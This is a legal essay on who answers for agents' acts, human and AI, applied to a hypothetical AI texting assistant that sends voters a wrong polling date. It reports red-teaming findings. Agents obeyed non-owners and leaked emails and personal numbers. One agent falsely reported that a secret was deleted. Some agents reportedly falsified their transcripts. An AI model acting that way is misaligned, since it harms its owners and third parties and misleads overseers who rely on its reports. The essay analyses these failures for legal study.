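In *Monir v Wood*, the judge, Nicklin (2018), held Wood liable under the ordinary law of agency. Wood had set up the Twitter account, could change its password at any time, and had put Langley in charge of it. Langley could be Wood's legal agent without a contract or a wage. It was enough that Wood had tasked Langley with campaigning for him and that Langley posted the tweet in the course of that work.

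Wood had told members not to post anything racist or libellous, and Nicklin believed him, but the instruction made no difference to liability. Nicklin relied on *Colonial Mutual Life* (1931), in which the High Court of Australia held an insurance company liable for a canvasser's slanders about a rival company. Although the canvasser's contract forbade such remarks, the company was liable because it had sent the canvasser out to persuade people and had let the canvasser choose the arguments.

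Wood had also been a lax supervisor. He first told Langley to get approval for every post, then dropped the requirement as impractical. He later learned that Langley had published material Wood considered racist on another politician's account, but kept him on because the campaign needed him. These facts make the result easier to accept, though Monir did not have to prove that Wood had been careless under Nicklin's reasoning.

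Monir's lawyers also wanted the court to apply the broad definition of an agent from election law. Nicklin refused because that definition applies to election offences, but he thought the election cases showed that candidates "cannot hide behind their ignorance" of what their agents do. He left open whether Wood was also vicariously liable on the ground that the relationship was akin to employment.

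Once Wood learned of the tweet, he was liable on a further ground. According to Inforrm's *Case Law, Monir v Wood* (2019), he did not delete it until the police contacted him. The court ordered him to pay £40,000. Antoniou (2019), in *High Court awards damages for libellous child grooming tweet*, treats the case as a warning to anyone who sets up a social media account and lets others post on it.

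Langley wrote the tweet but paid nothing, because Monir had decided he was not worth suing. The branch had no assets and no legal personality, and UKIP's national rules made branches responsible for their own actions. The whole loss therefore fell on Wood, a volunteer. That is a harsh result for an informal group, although Wood could have taken the account away from Langley more easily than anyone else.

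### Unions and protest movements

American law has been more protective of unions since 1932. Early in the twentieth century, in the *Danbury Hatters* case, a hat manufacturer won damages from individual union members over a boycott their union had organised. Opponents of that outcome wanted Congress to make it harder to hold people responsible for what others in their union did.

Congress did so in section 6 of the Norris–LaGuardia Act, which remains unchanged in the U.S. Code. The section protects organisations that take part or have an interest in a labour dispute, along with their officers and members. A federal court may hold them responsible for other people's unlawful acts only on "clear proof" that they actually participated in the acts, actually authorised them, or ratified them after actually learning of them.

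In *United Brotherhood of Carpenters v. United States* (1947), the US Supreme Court explained what "authorised" means here. Unions and lumber companies around San Francisco had agreed not to handle products from firms that failed to meet their wage terms, which kept out competitors from other states. The companies pleaded no contest to a charge of antitrust conspiracy, and a jury convicted the unions. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the trial judge had not told the jury about section 6, and gave the companies a new chance to defend themselves.

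Under the Court's reading, a union answers for an officer's offence only if it expressly authorised the act, or acts of that type and quality, or granted some other authority from which the act necessarily followed. It is not enough that the officer was doing the union's work at the time. But the Court said that a union could not protect itself with a standing order forbidding its officers to make illegal agreements. If it knowingly helped carry out such an agreement, a jury could find that the union had authorised the agreement.

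Section 6 has never covered state courts or disputes unrelated to labour. Later in 1947 Congress brought back ordinary agency rules for unfair labour practices and for lawsuits over union contracts.

The Supreme Court gave political movements similar protection under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and the right to join with others for political ends. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality. Some supporters stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of black customers who went in. A few people committed or threatened violence. A Mississippi judge ordered nearly all the defendants to pay for the business the merchants had lost over seven years. Those ordered to pay included the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Charles Evers, who had led the boycott.

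In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court reversed that judgment. People who had used violence could be liable for the damage they had caused, but nobody was liable merely for attending the NAACP's weekly meetings or leading a peaceful boycott. The Mississippi judge had treated the NAACP's failure to repudiate Evers's conduct as approval. The Supreme Court held that the NAACP was responsible only for what its agents did within their actual or apparent authority, and for conduct that it knew about and specifically ratified. There was no evidence that the NAACP had authorised the violence or even known of particular incidents.

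The Court took its main reason from Justice William Douglas's dissent in *National Association For Advancement of Colored People v. Overstreet* (1966). The trial judge in that case had remarked that the national NAACP and its local branch were "just affiliated". Douglas warned that making the national NAACP pay for a branch's misconduct that it had neither authorised nor ratified could destroy the national organisation.

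Under *Claiborne*, an organisation can still be responsible for what its unpaid helpers do. A few weeks before that decision, the Supreme Court ruled against a non-profit publisher of safety codes in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. Volunteers at the society had used its name to damage a manufacturer that competed with one of their employers. The society was liable under antitrust law because the volunteers had acted with apparent authority. It had appointed them to interpret its codes, whereas the NAACP had given nobody even apparent authority to threaten customers.

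### A television company and its retailer

Companies that sell through independent dealers have much less protection. In 2009 Thomas Krakauer began receiving calls advertising the satellite television company Dish Network, though he had put his number on the national Do-Not-Call list six years earlier. The calls came from Satellite Systems Network (SSN), a separate firm that sold Dish subscriptions. Krakauer sued Dish on behalf of everyone SSN had called in the same way.

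The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows lawsuits over calls made "by or on behalf of" a company. A jury found that SSN had been Dish's legal agent and awarded $400 for each call. The trial judge tripled the damages to more than $61 million for 18,066 people because Dish had broken the law wilfully and knowingly.

In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, Dish argued that SSN was not its agent because their contract made SSN an independent contractor. The appeals court rejected this defence in an opinion by Wilkinson (2019). Agency law protects outsiders, who never see such a contract and gain nothing from it, so the court looked at how the two companies had behaved. The contract itself let Dish decide what technology SSN used and what records SSN kept. SSN used Dish's name and logo, and Dish had told 46 state attorneys general that it had authority over SSN's compliance with the telemarketing rules.

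Dish also argued that SSN had exceeded its authority, because Dish had occasionally told it to obey the law. The trial judge called these warnings "empty words". Witnesses had testified that Dish knew of the illegal calls, did nothing serious about them and profited from the sales. The jury instructions allowed jurors to treat a principal as having consented to an agent's conduct if the principal knew of similar past acts and did not object.

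Dish's silence therefore helped to make it liable, although the NAACP's silence had not been enough to make the NAACP liable. Dish knew about the calls, had contractual power over the caller and received the customers, whereas the NAACP had no specific knowledge of the violence and had given the boycott no money.

A lawyer for an industry group that had supported Dish objected that the decision distorts agency law, according to Legal Newsline's *$61M decision against Dish for conduct of other company distorts the law*. Businesses do need to know when they will be liable for a dealer's conduct, and it is hard to predict how a jury will view the whole relationship. But Wilkinson did not make every company liable for its dealers. A company can still hire a true independent contractor if it gives up the control it would have over an agent. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case, according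 to Bailey Glasser's *Krakauer v. Dish Network LLC*.

### The fake Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting later. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs.

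Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign had paid him about $260,000, mainly to help get Phillips onto the ballot in other states. The campaign denied any part in the calls and condemned them. Kramer said he had acted alone and wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false number. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that passed the calls on to other networks and vouched for the number, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. His lawyer had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it.

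The League of Women Voters and three individual voters also sued Kramer and companies that had transmitted the calls. Neither the Phillips campaign nor ElevenLabs was a target of the fines, the prosecution or the lawsuit.

The campaign would have been at greater legal risk under English election law, because a paid consultant who helps a candidate get onto the ballot is probably part of the candidate's team, and so an agent, whatever the candidate knew. Under *Monir* the campaign would probably not be liable, because it had hired Kramer to collect signatures, not to send messages to voters. *Claiborne* would protect it because it did not authorise or ratify the calls. The facts also differ greatly from those in *Krakauer*, since the calls did not carry Phillips's name and nobody showed that the campaign knew about them.

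Kramer supplied the script, the magician made the recording, and the software only imitated a voice, so it was easy to identify who had decided to mislead voters. No AI agent took part. If Kramer had instead told an AI agent to help a candidate in New Hampshire, and the agent had made the call without being told to, the regulator and the prosecutor would have had a much harder case against him. It would then have mattered far more whether the campaign should answer for the call.

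### Why the rules differ

The rules differ in what they take from the principal and in how much an order to behave properly counts in the principal's favour.

| Rule | Helpers it covers | Effect of an order not to do wrong | What the principal can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| English election law | Anyone on the campaign team | Helps only as part of a narrow defence | The seat |
| *Monir v Wood* | A person given a task on the principal's behalf | None, if the act was part of the task | Damages |
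| Norris–LaGuardia, section 6 | Officers, members and agents in a labour dispute | Can help, unless it is a sham | Damages, or a conviction |
| *Claiborne* | Members and supporters of a political association | Can be evidence that there was no authority | Damages |
| *Krakauer* | An outside firm that the principal controls | None, if the principal does not enforce it | Damages, here set by statute |

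The difference in remedies explains part of the contrast. Removing an elected candidate who was not personally at fault is easier to justify than awarding damages, because the candidate had no right to win by cheating and only returns to the position of someone who was not elected. Damages take money that the defendant already had, and in *Claiborne* they could have ruined people who had done nothing except attend meetings.

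This explanation has limits, because losing an office and being barred from the next election can hurt a politician more than a £40,000 judgment. Voiding an election also cancels the choice of thousands of honest voters. Mawrey answers that a candidate who wins by breaking the rules was never democratically elected, just as an athlete who cheats has not won the race.

Freedom of association explains why American judges protect the NAACP more than Dish. People will hesitate to lead a boycott if they may have to pay for harm that strangers do in its name, and unpopular groups are the most exposed because their opponents have a reason to sue them. Joining Dish's network of satellite television dealers is not a political act. English law also protects political association, but each side in an election gains if its helpers cheat, which gives election courts a reason to hold candidates responsible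 for what their helpers do.

The power to exclude a helper also matters. Wood could have changed the password and Dish could have enforced its contract, but the NAACP could not have stopped people from standing on a public street and writing down names. The merchants argued that the boycott's leaders should at least have replaced the watchers, but the Supreme Court would not hold the leaders liable merely for failing to act.

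English candidates are the exception, since they may answer for canvassers they never appointed and cannot easily remove. In practice they have some protection, because they do not answer for people unconnected with the campaign. A candidate who learns that a supporter is cheating can refuse the help and tell the team to stop working with that person.

### When the volunteers are software

The main reason for leniency in *Claiborne* does not apply to a party's relationship with its own AI agent. Software has no political beliefs and no right to associate with anyone. A party can switch off a texting assistant without expelling a member or silencing a supporter. Checking the assistant's messages before they go out is also less intrusive than reading everything a volunteer writes.

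A large judgment over an AI assistant's mistakes could bankrupt a small political group as surely as one over its members' violence, and Douglas was worried about that kind of destruction. But the First Amendment has never excused a political group from paying when its employee drives a van into a cyclist, and a party that uses a faulty assistant is in the same position as the van's owner. *Claiborne* protects people from being held liable for others' acts merely because they belong to the same movement.

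The answer changes if a supporter uses their own AI agent without the party asking them to. Suppose a retired teacher tells a personal AI assistant to help a candidate, and it sends false messages to hundreds of neighbours. The party doesn't control the assistant's account and may not know the teacher's name. If the party had to pay for the harm, it would be answering for the teacher's conduct, and the reasons for protecting political association apply in full. The teacher is still responsible for any fault of their own.

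This difference could tempt a party that would be liable for its own assistant to encourage supporters to use theirs instead, and then describe everything they did as spontaneous. *Krakauer* suggests that a court could respond by asking whether the party had supplied the voter list, the instructions or its logo, whether it knew of earlier false messages, and whether it kept using the results. A statement on the party's website that supporters' AI agents act independently would count for little against such evidence.

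Scale is another reason for less leniency. The Supreme Court could treat the violence in Claiborne County as a small part of a large and mostly peaceful movement, partly because there was a limit to what each person could do. One volunteer with a texting assistant can reach more voters in an afternoon than a team of canvassers could in a month. If each volunteer can send 40,000 messages, a rule that excuses an organisation for the occasional bad volunteer leaves many more victims without compensation.

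Written instructions deserve the same scepticism that courts showed towards Wood and Dish. A vendor can easily add a line telling its assistant never to send false information about voting. Under *Monir*, that line would not protect a principal who had delegated the whole job of writing to voters. Under *Krakauer*, a court would ask whether anybody checked that the assistant obeyed it. A technical barrier, such as software that blocks any message containing a polling date until a person approves it, would be much better evidence that the principal wanted the instruction followed.

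### The wrong date under each rule

If the invented election had taken place in England, the volunteer would be the candidate's agent because the party gave the volunteer access to its tools for the campaign. The candidate would not need to have known about the assistant. But the candidate would still keep the seat, because nobody committed a corrupt or illegal practice. Since the Elections Act 2022, the offence of undue influence has included acts designed to deceive voters about how an election is run. The assistant gave the false date by mistake, and neither the volunteer nor anyone at the party meant to deceive voters.

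If the volunteer had instead typed the wrong date on purpose, to keep the other side's supporters at home, the English candidate could lose the seat even if the party had forbidden such messages. The candidate could hardly describe 40,000 texts as trivial. In India the challengers would need to prove that the candidate or the candidate's election agent had consented, or that the texts had materially affected the result. English election law holds candidates responsible for offences by a very wide range of people, but not for honest errors.

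*Monir* fits the party's position better. The party set up the volunteers' access, could close their accounts, and left the wording to whoever used the assistant. If the texts had falsely called the opposing candidate a criminal, the party could be liable for libel in England, where the victim does not have to prove that the publisher was careless. An individual party official could be liable for the same reason if the local branch, like Wood's, had no separate legal existence. But a wrong polling date damages nobody's reputation, so the voters would have to sue for some other tort.

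Section 6 would not apply, because an election is not a labour dispute. If a court applied its standard anyway, the party would probably not be liable. It authorised messages about the election but not false ones, and a false date does not necessarily follow from permission to send texts. The voters could argue that some errors were certain to follow from letting an AI agent write to so many people without review. That argument is stronger for software than for a human organiser, but it stretches a standard that Congress wrote to limit liability.

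*Claiborne* would protect the candidate, who authorised nothing and had never heard of the assistant, but it would protect the party much less. The NAACP had not authorised violence, whereas the party gave volunteers a tool for sending election messages in its name, so the volunteer probably had apparent authority to send them.

Under *Krakauer*, the party could not rely on a contract clause saying that the vendor acts independently. It would have a better argument that the vendor differs from SSN, because the vendor designed its own product and probably serves many campaigns, while SSN sold only Dish's services at the time of the calls and Dish controlled SSN's technology. That argument would be weaker if voters had complained about wrong dates in an earlier batch of texts and the party had kept the assistant running.

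Krakauer could also recover money without proving any loss, because Congress had allowed up to $500 for each unlawful call. The 40,000 voters cannot use the same law, because the Do-Not-Call rules cover sales calls and not a party's appeals for votes. Unless a legislature sets a similar sum for false voting information, the voters may be able to show that the party should answer for the texts and still recover almost nothing.

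## Sub-agents and proof of who authorised them

The volunteer gave the assistant a goal, and the assistant started a sub-agent to write and send the texts to the 40,000 voters. No person chose that sub-agent. People who act for others also delegate work, and agency law has old rules about who is responsible when they do.

Suppose a homeowner asks an estate agent to sell a house, and the estate agent asks a freelance colleague to show buyers around. Under §3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the colleague is a sub-agent, someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal, here the homeowner. The sub-agent is legally an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. If the colleague tells a buyer that a leaking roof is new, the buyer may have claims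 against the colleague, the estate agent and the homeowner.

The estate agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a sub-agent. Homeowners often give it without saying so, since few expect one person to attend every viewing. But if the estate agent had promised to conduct every viewing personally, the colleague would be only the estate agent's helper, and the homeowner would not ordinarily answer for the remark about the roof.

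A co-agent works directly for the same principal as another agent. A shop manager who hires a cashier has appointed a co-agent, because the cashier works for the shop and not for the manager. If the cashier carelessly injures a customer, the shop may have to pay, but the manager does not unless they were also at fault.

English law has similar categories but gives the principal less help against a sub-agent. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), a textile company told Barclays to insure cotton goods in Beirut. Barclays passed the job to another bank, which failed to insure the goods, and a fire destroyed them. The textile company could not sue the second bank because they had no contract with each other, and a clause in its contract with Barclays protected Barclays. Since *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), an English principal can sometimes sue a sub-agent for carelessness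 without a contract.

### When the appointing agent is software

These rules assume that the person in the middle can pay. According to H2O, a human agent is always liable for their own torts, whether or not the principal is liable too. The homeowner could therefore sue an estate agent who picked a bad colleague. An AI agent pays no damages, and nobody can sue it for picking a bad sub-agent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, notes that a computer program does not become a legal agent by serving as an intermediary.

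*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a system in which each AI agent in a chain is responsible to the agent that gave it the task. If agent A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, A has no contract with C. B has to check C's work, answers to A for any failure, and then seeks compensation from C. Building contractors and their subcontractors work in much the same way.

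The system makes sense if A, B and C stand for companies. If B is only a program, somebody else has to supply the money. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would require a financial deposit before each agent starts work, to cover failures. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An AI agent can accept liability only if its owner or an insurer has promised to pay. The second option is more useful because it doesn't depend on such a promise.

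The proposal also does little for strangers, because its liability comes from contracts, and a passer-by whom C injures has no contract with anyone in the chain. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, look at American tort law, which does protect strangers. A person who carelessly picks the first AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. When that agent picks others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely to fit, because the person did not make the later choices but could have watched or limited them. The law requires more supervision when the risk is greater, so an agent that orders materials for a new public library needs more than one that books a holiday.

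Gabison and Xian add that holding only the coordinating agent liable would not encourage anyone to improve the sub-agents. That is a fair concern when different companies supply them, but it matters much less when one vendor supplies them all.

Poor supervision is hard to prove when the sub-agents deal mainly with one another and the human sees only the coordinating agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts might then infer carelessness from the harm itself. English judges did this in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong, but barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully.

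### Whose authority reaches the sub-agent

The simplest kind of delegation is an AI agent that starts copies of itself for one task. An AI travel agent might start 20 copies to read the websites of 20 hotels. All the copies' authority comes from the same user. In law, an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has, but it may pass on all of it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, which lets the copy do anything the original could do, from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources. A copy that reads a hotel's website does not need the user's payment card. If the copies get full delegation, 21 programs can spend the user's money instead of one.

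Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires. They also suggest separate permissions that determine what an agent may grant to others, which resembles the requirement in §3.15 that a human agent have authority to appoint a sub-agent.

An AI agent can also pass work to another company's agent. *RAILS* (2026) gives the example of a logistics agent told to book freight space below a maximum fee. The logistics agent asks a broker's agent to find the space, and the broker's agent asks a carrier's agent to book it. The authority to book comes from the logistics agent's owner. This chain has fewer gaps than a chain of copies, because the broker and the carrier are companies that can pay. Each company may be a sub-agent or an independent contractor, depending on its contract and how much control it accepts.

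An agent in this chain can appear to have more authority than it was given if the fee limit isn't passed on. The broker's agent has no actual authority to exceed the limit, but the carrier may not know about the limit. If the owner's own conduct gave the carrier good reason to think the price was acceptable, the owner could be bound through apparent authority. Otherwise the carrier would have to bring any claim against the broker.

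Companies have few standard ways to prevent this. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets them pass tasks to one another. According to *AIP* (2026), neither protocol provides a way to verify the first agent's authority, limit the second agent's authority or record the handover. OAuth, an older standard that lets one program act for a user on another company's service, can record who acted for whom. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that recording who delegated to whom does not narrow the authority at each step.

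Agents of different owners may also deal with each other without either delegating to the other, as when a tenant's AI agent negotiates the rent with a landlord's. If the tenant's agent says the tenant has agreed to a higher rent, this alone does not bind the tenant, because apparent authority must come from something the principal, here the tenant, said or did.

This boundary is harder to keep in software because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's messages as the same kind of text, and it may act on either.

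### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people other than its owner give an AI agent instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers interacted with six agents and were encouraged to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Each ran day and night on its own virtual machine, could send email and run commands, and took part in group chats. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

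The agents carried out most requests from non-owners, including some that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. The study gives no percentage. Shapira and colleagues tested whether serious failures could occur in realistic conditions and did not try to estimate how often. The testers were looking for weaknesses, so "most" is not a rate for AI agents in general.

This study is the source of the email disclosure that Cheong and colleagues describe, in which an agent gave a non-owner the senders and subjects of 124 emails and the full text of nine of them. Another agent released social security and bank account numbers that the researchers had invented for its owner. A non-owner also persuaded the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox.

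The agents refused some requests. Doug would not arrange a meeting with its owner for a non-owner, and another agent declined to help forge an email's sender. The software was also at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and humans started most of what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the faults, but they are less hopeful about the confusion over who is in charge. The agents' instructions stated who their owner was, and the agents had no way to check whether this was true.

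Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault for the wiped email setup: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent such broad powers, and the company that trained the model. They do not choose among them, and they conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

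That conclusion is more accurate about the technology than about the law. A court still has to decide the case even if the software was badly designed for assigning blame.

### When an outsider gives the instruction

Under §8.09 of the Restatement, a legal agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal has designated. A stranger is neither, so a stranger's instruction gives the agent no actual authority, and the agent's owner would not ordinarily have to honour a purchase made on that instruction. The seller could still rely on apparent authority if the owner's conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent was authorised.

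An employer can be liable for an employee's tort no matter who gave the particular instruction. If a receptionist at a clinic gives a patient's file to a plausible caller, the clinic may be liable, because handling files is the receptionist's job. By the same reasoning, a company that uses an AI agent to manage its email should be liable if the agent gives a customer's messages to a stranger.

A worker can take orders from another firm without becoming its employee. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm had told the driver what to lift, and the hire contract described him as the firm's servant. The House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable, because it had kept control over how he worked the crane. Someone who sends a request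 to another person's AI agent usually has much less control over the agent than the loading firm had over the driver.

The analogy with a deceived receptionist is weaker if the outsider takes full control of the agent and uses it to attack somebody, because the agent is then doing the outsider's work rather than the owner's. The owner may still be directly liable for leaving the agent unprotected, especially now that *Agents of Chaos* has made the danger public.

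Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion using Promise Theory, a way of describing systems whose parts make their own choices. Under its Downstream Principle, whoever accepts a request is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. Burgess holds the owner of AI agents ultimately responsible for what they accept.

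This is a good answer to an owner who says "I never told it to do that", but it understates the outsider's responsibility. Burgess expects attempts to shift responsibility back to the sender to end in frustration, but tort law regularly holds both sides liable. The caller who tricked the receptionist is liable for that deception, even if the clinic is liable too. The victim's practical difficulty is finding the caller.

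Sometimes the owner is the victim, as when Ash's owner lost the email setup and had to reinstall it. An owner in that position could sue the person who asked for the deletion, or perhaps the software's supplier, but would have to explain why the agent took orders from other people.

### What logs, identifiers and signatures can prove

To apply these rules, a court has to know who gave which instruction. The most obvious evidence is the log, a record of what the agent received and did. Yao writes that in the case of Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship, a court would read his instruction, the agent's searches and messages, the negotiation, any approvals and the warnings he saw on screen. The court could then separate what Heyneman ordered from what the agent chose. If the software also recorded which account sent each instruction, the log could show whether an outsider was involved.

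A log can still be wrong or incomplete. Ash reported that a secret was gone when it was not, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A court should therefore give more weight to records that the agent cannot alter, such as those of an email server or a bank, than to the agent's own account.

Outsiders can use an agent identifier to check which agent they are dealing with and who owns it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording ownership, which ties the agent to a responsible human, separately from delegation, which lets the agent act for a limited time. The owner would sign a digital credential that names the agent, expires on a set date and can be revoked early.

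Such a credential could prove that a particular agent had its owner's permission on a particular day, but not that the owner wanted a specific act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that identifying an agent exactly does not prevent it from misusing permissions wider than its task requires.

*AIP* proposes recording handovers between agents in a digital pass. The pass gains a signed block each time one agent delegates to another, so a service at the end of the chain can check every step. Each block takes up less than 400 bytes, and in a trial with several working agents the system added less than 0.1% to the total running time. It rejected all 600 attacks in a series of tests.

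A signed record can prove that nobody widened a permission along the way, but not that the permission was sensible to begin with. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, notes that a language model may have chosen the original permission. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent sign a report on the work of the agent it appointed. The signature would prove where the report came from, but the report could still be false.

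Revoking a permission may not stop the agent either. The November survey describes a system called VERA, in which an agent shared by several parties keeps working as long as one of them still authorises it. A party that withdraws could therefore prove that it had revoked its permission while the agent carried on for the others.

No common standard for these records exists yet. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI agent initiative whose priorities include identity and authorisation. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, reports that NIST, in one of its projects, treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business use. Even where a chain exists, services describe permissions in different terms, so a computer cannot reliably check whether one step grants more authority than the one before it. A draft standard called AIMS would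 preserve information about both the user and the system for later audit. The November survey still describes competing approaches.

All these records concern technical permission. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that somebody technically authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. Their proposal, published in November, would put AI agents on a register that ties each one to an identified person or company. The register would cover agents that other agents create, including copies. Each agent would carry a legal document that software can read and check whenever the agent acts.

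An injured person could use the register, much like a car's number plate, to find out whom to contact, but a court would still have to decide whether the person named was liable. The register would also be of little use against unregistered agents, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits.

They leave open whether a credential that overstates what the principal allowed could create apparent authority. It probably should if the principal issued it, because the outsider is then relying on something the principal did. A stranger's forgery should not bind the principal unless the principal's carelessness made it believable.

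### The sub-agent that sent the texts

Neither the assistant nor its sub-agent is a person, so §3.15 applies to the invented case only by analogy. If the volunteer had picked the assistant to do work that the volunteer had promised to do, the assistant would resemble a sub-agent, and the volunteer would be responsible to the party for its mistakes. But the party chose the assistant and supplied it to volunteers. The volunteer and the assistant are therefore more like co-agents, as the cashier and the shop manager are, so the volunteer answers only for their own carelessness.

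The program that sent the texts is more like a true sub-agent, because the assistant started it. The party had licensed a product that worked this way, so a court could find that the party had allowed the delegation. A human in the assistant's place would answer to the party for the wrong date and might also be liable to the voters. The assistant cannot pay damages, so the voters would have to sue the party for poor supervision or the vendor for poor design. The candidate appointed nobody, and the model developer supplied a model without giving anyone a task.

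The sub-agent had the same authority from the party as the assistant did. Nobody had limited how many voters the assistant, or anything it started, could text, so one volunteer's request reached 40,000 people.

Better records would settle some of the facts but not the legal questions.

| Record | What it could show about the texts | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | That the volunteer typed only a goal, and whether the wrong date first appeared in the assistant's plan or the sub-agent's message | Whether a careful vendor would have added a check |
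| Agent identifier | That the sub-agent was working through the party's account | Whether anyone at the party approved the wording |
| Signed delegation record | That permission to text the whole list passed from the party to the assistant and then to the sub-agent | Whether the party should have given such broad permission |
| Entry in a legal register | Which person or company was registered as responsible for the sub-agent | Whether a false polling date is a tort |

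The voters could also rely on *Byrne v Boadle*, because a wrong polling date does not usually reach 40,000 phones if somebody has checked it, and the voters cannot see how the assistant works. They might then not have to identify the careless decision, but they would still need to persuade a court to award damages for a lost vote.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. A text message is just as hard to take back. If the assistant had stopped before sending, a person could have noticed the date. But Tomašev and colleagues also warn against placing people in a chain merely to absorb liability. A volunteer with ten seconds to approve 40,000 messages would be in that position, unlike a party official with the election calendar and enough time to read the message.

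If a stranger had given the assistant the wrong polling date, the stranger would be the main wrongdoer and might have intended to mislead voters, which no one in the invented case did. The party would still have to explain why its assistant accepted the date from someone it could not identify.

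## Command responsibility and the duty to supervise

Suppose an official of the state party reads one of the texts an hour after it goes out, notices the wrong date, and does nothing. The official wrote no message and gave no order. The official would not be vicariously liable, because that liability falls on employers and the official employs nobody. International criminal law has a doctrine for leaders who ignore wrongdoing, called command responsibility. A superior can go to prison for crimes they neither committed nor ordered if they had the power to prevent or punish those crimes and failed to use it.

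### What a prosecutor must prove

The doctrine covers only the gravest crimes, such as genocide and war crimes. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

- The accused had effective control over a subordinate.
- The subordinate committed such a crime or was about to.
- The accused knew this or had reason to know it.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

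Effective control means the real ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's acts, whatever the formal rank. In 1992 guards killed and tortured prisoners at Čelebići, a camp in Bosnia run by Zdravko Mucić. His lawyers argued that nobody had formally appointed him for part of that time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia still convicted him in 1998, because the guards in fact took his orders. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated the local forces and had considerable influence, because he had no power to command the guards.

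*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) lists the factors judges use to decide such questions. Judges ask whether the accused could issue orders that people followed, discipline or replace those people, withdraw them from the fighting, and control their weapons and money. Disobeyed orders and a weak chain of command suggest that the accused lacked these powers.

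A superior has to take only necessary and reasonable measures. Necessary measures are those that would discharge the duty, and reasonable ones are those within the superior's actual power. Such measures include training troops in the laws of war, demanding reports, suspending violent soldiers and postponing an operation. A routine reminder to obey the law is not enough if the superior knows that a particular crime is coming.

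### The tests for soldiers and civilians

The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Its Article 28 sets one test for military commanders, including militia leaders who act as commanders, and a more lenient one for civilian superiors.

| | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knew of the crimes, or should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them |
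| Crimes covered | Those of forces under the commander's effective control | Those of subordinates under the superior's effective control, if they concern activities within the superior's responsibility and control |
| Duty | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or report them to the authorities | The same |

During a war, guards might beat prisoners at an army camp and at a factory that uses forced labour. If neither the colonel in charge of the camp nor the factory's director ever asked for reports, a court could still convict the colonel, because the "should have known" standard for military commanders includes a duty to find out. The director would probably escape conviction unless they had received a clear warning and chosen to ignore it.

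Buchan and Tsagourias describe the military test as a negligence test. It is stricter than the test used by the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which required that some warning was already available to the commander. Company executives and party officials are civilians, so even if Article 28 applied to their work, they would face a more lenient test than a military commander.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Judges have disagreed about what this means. The requirement makes little sense for a failure to punish, because that failure cannot have caused a crime that had already happened.

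### Yamashita and Bemba

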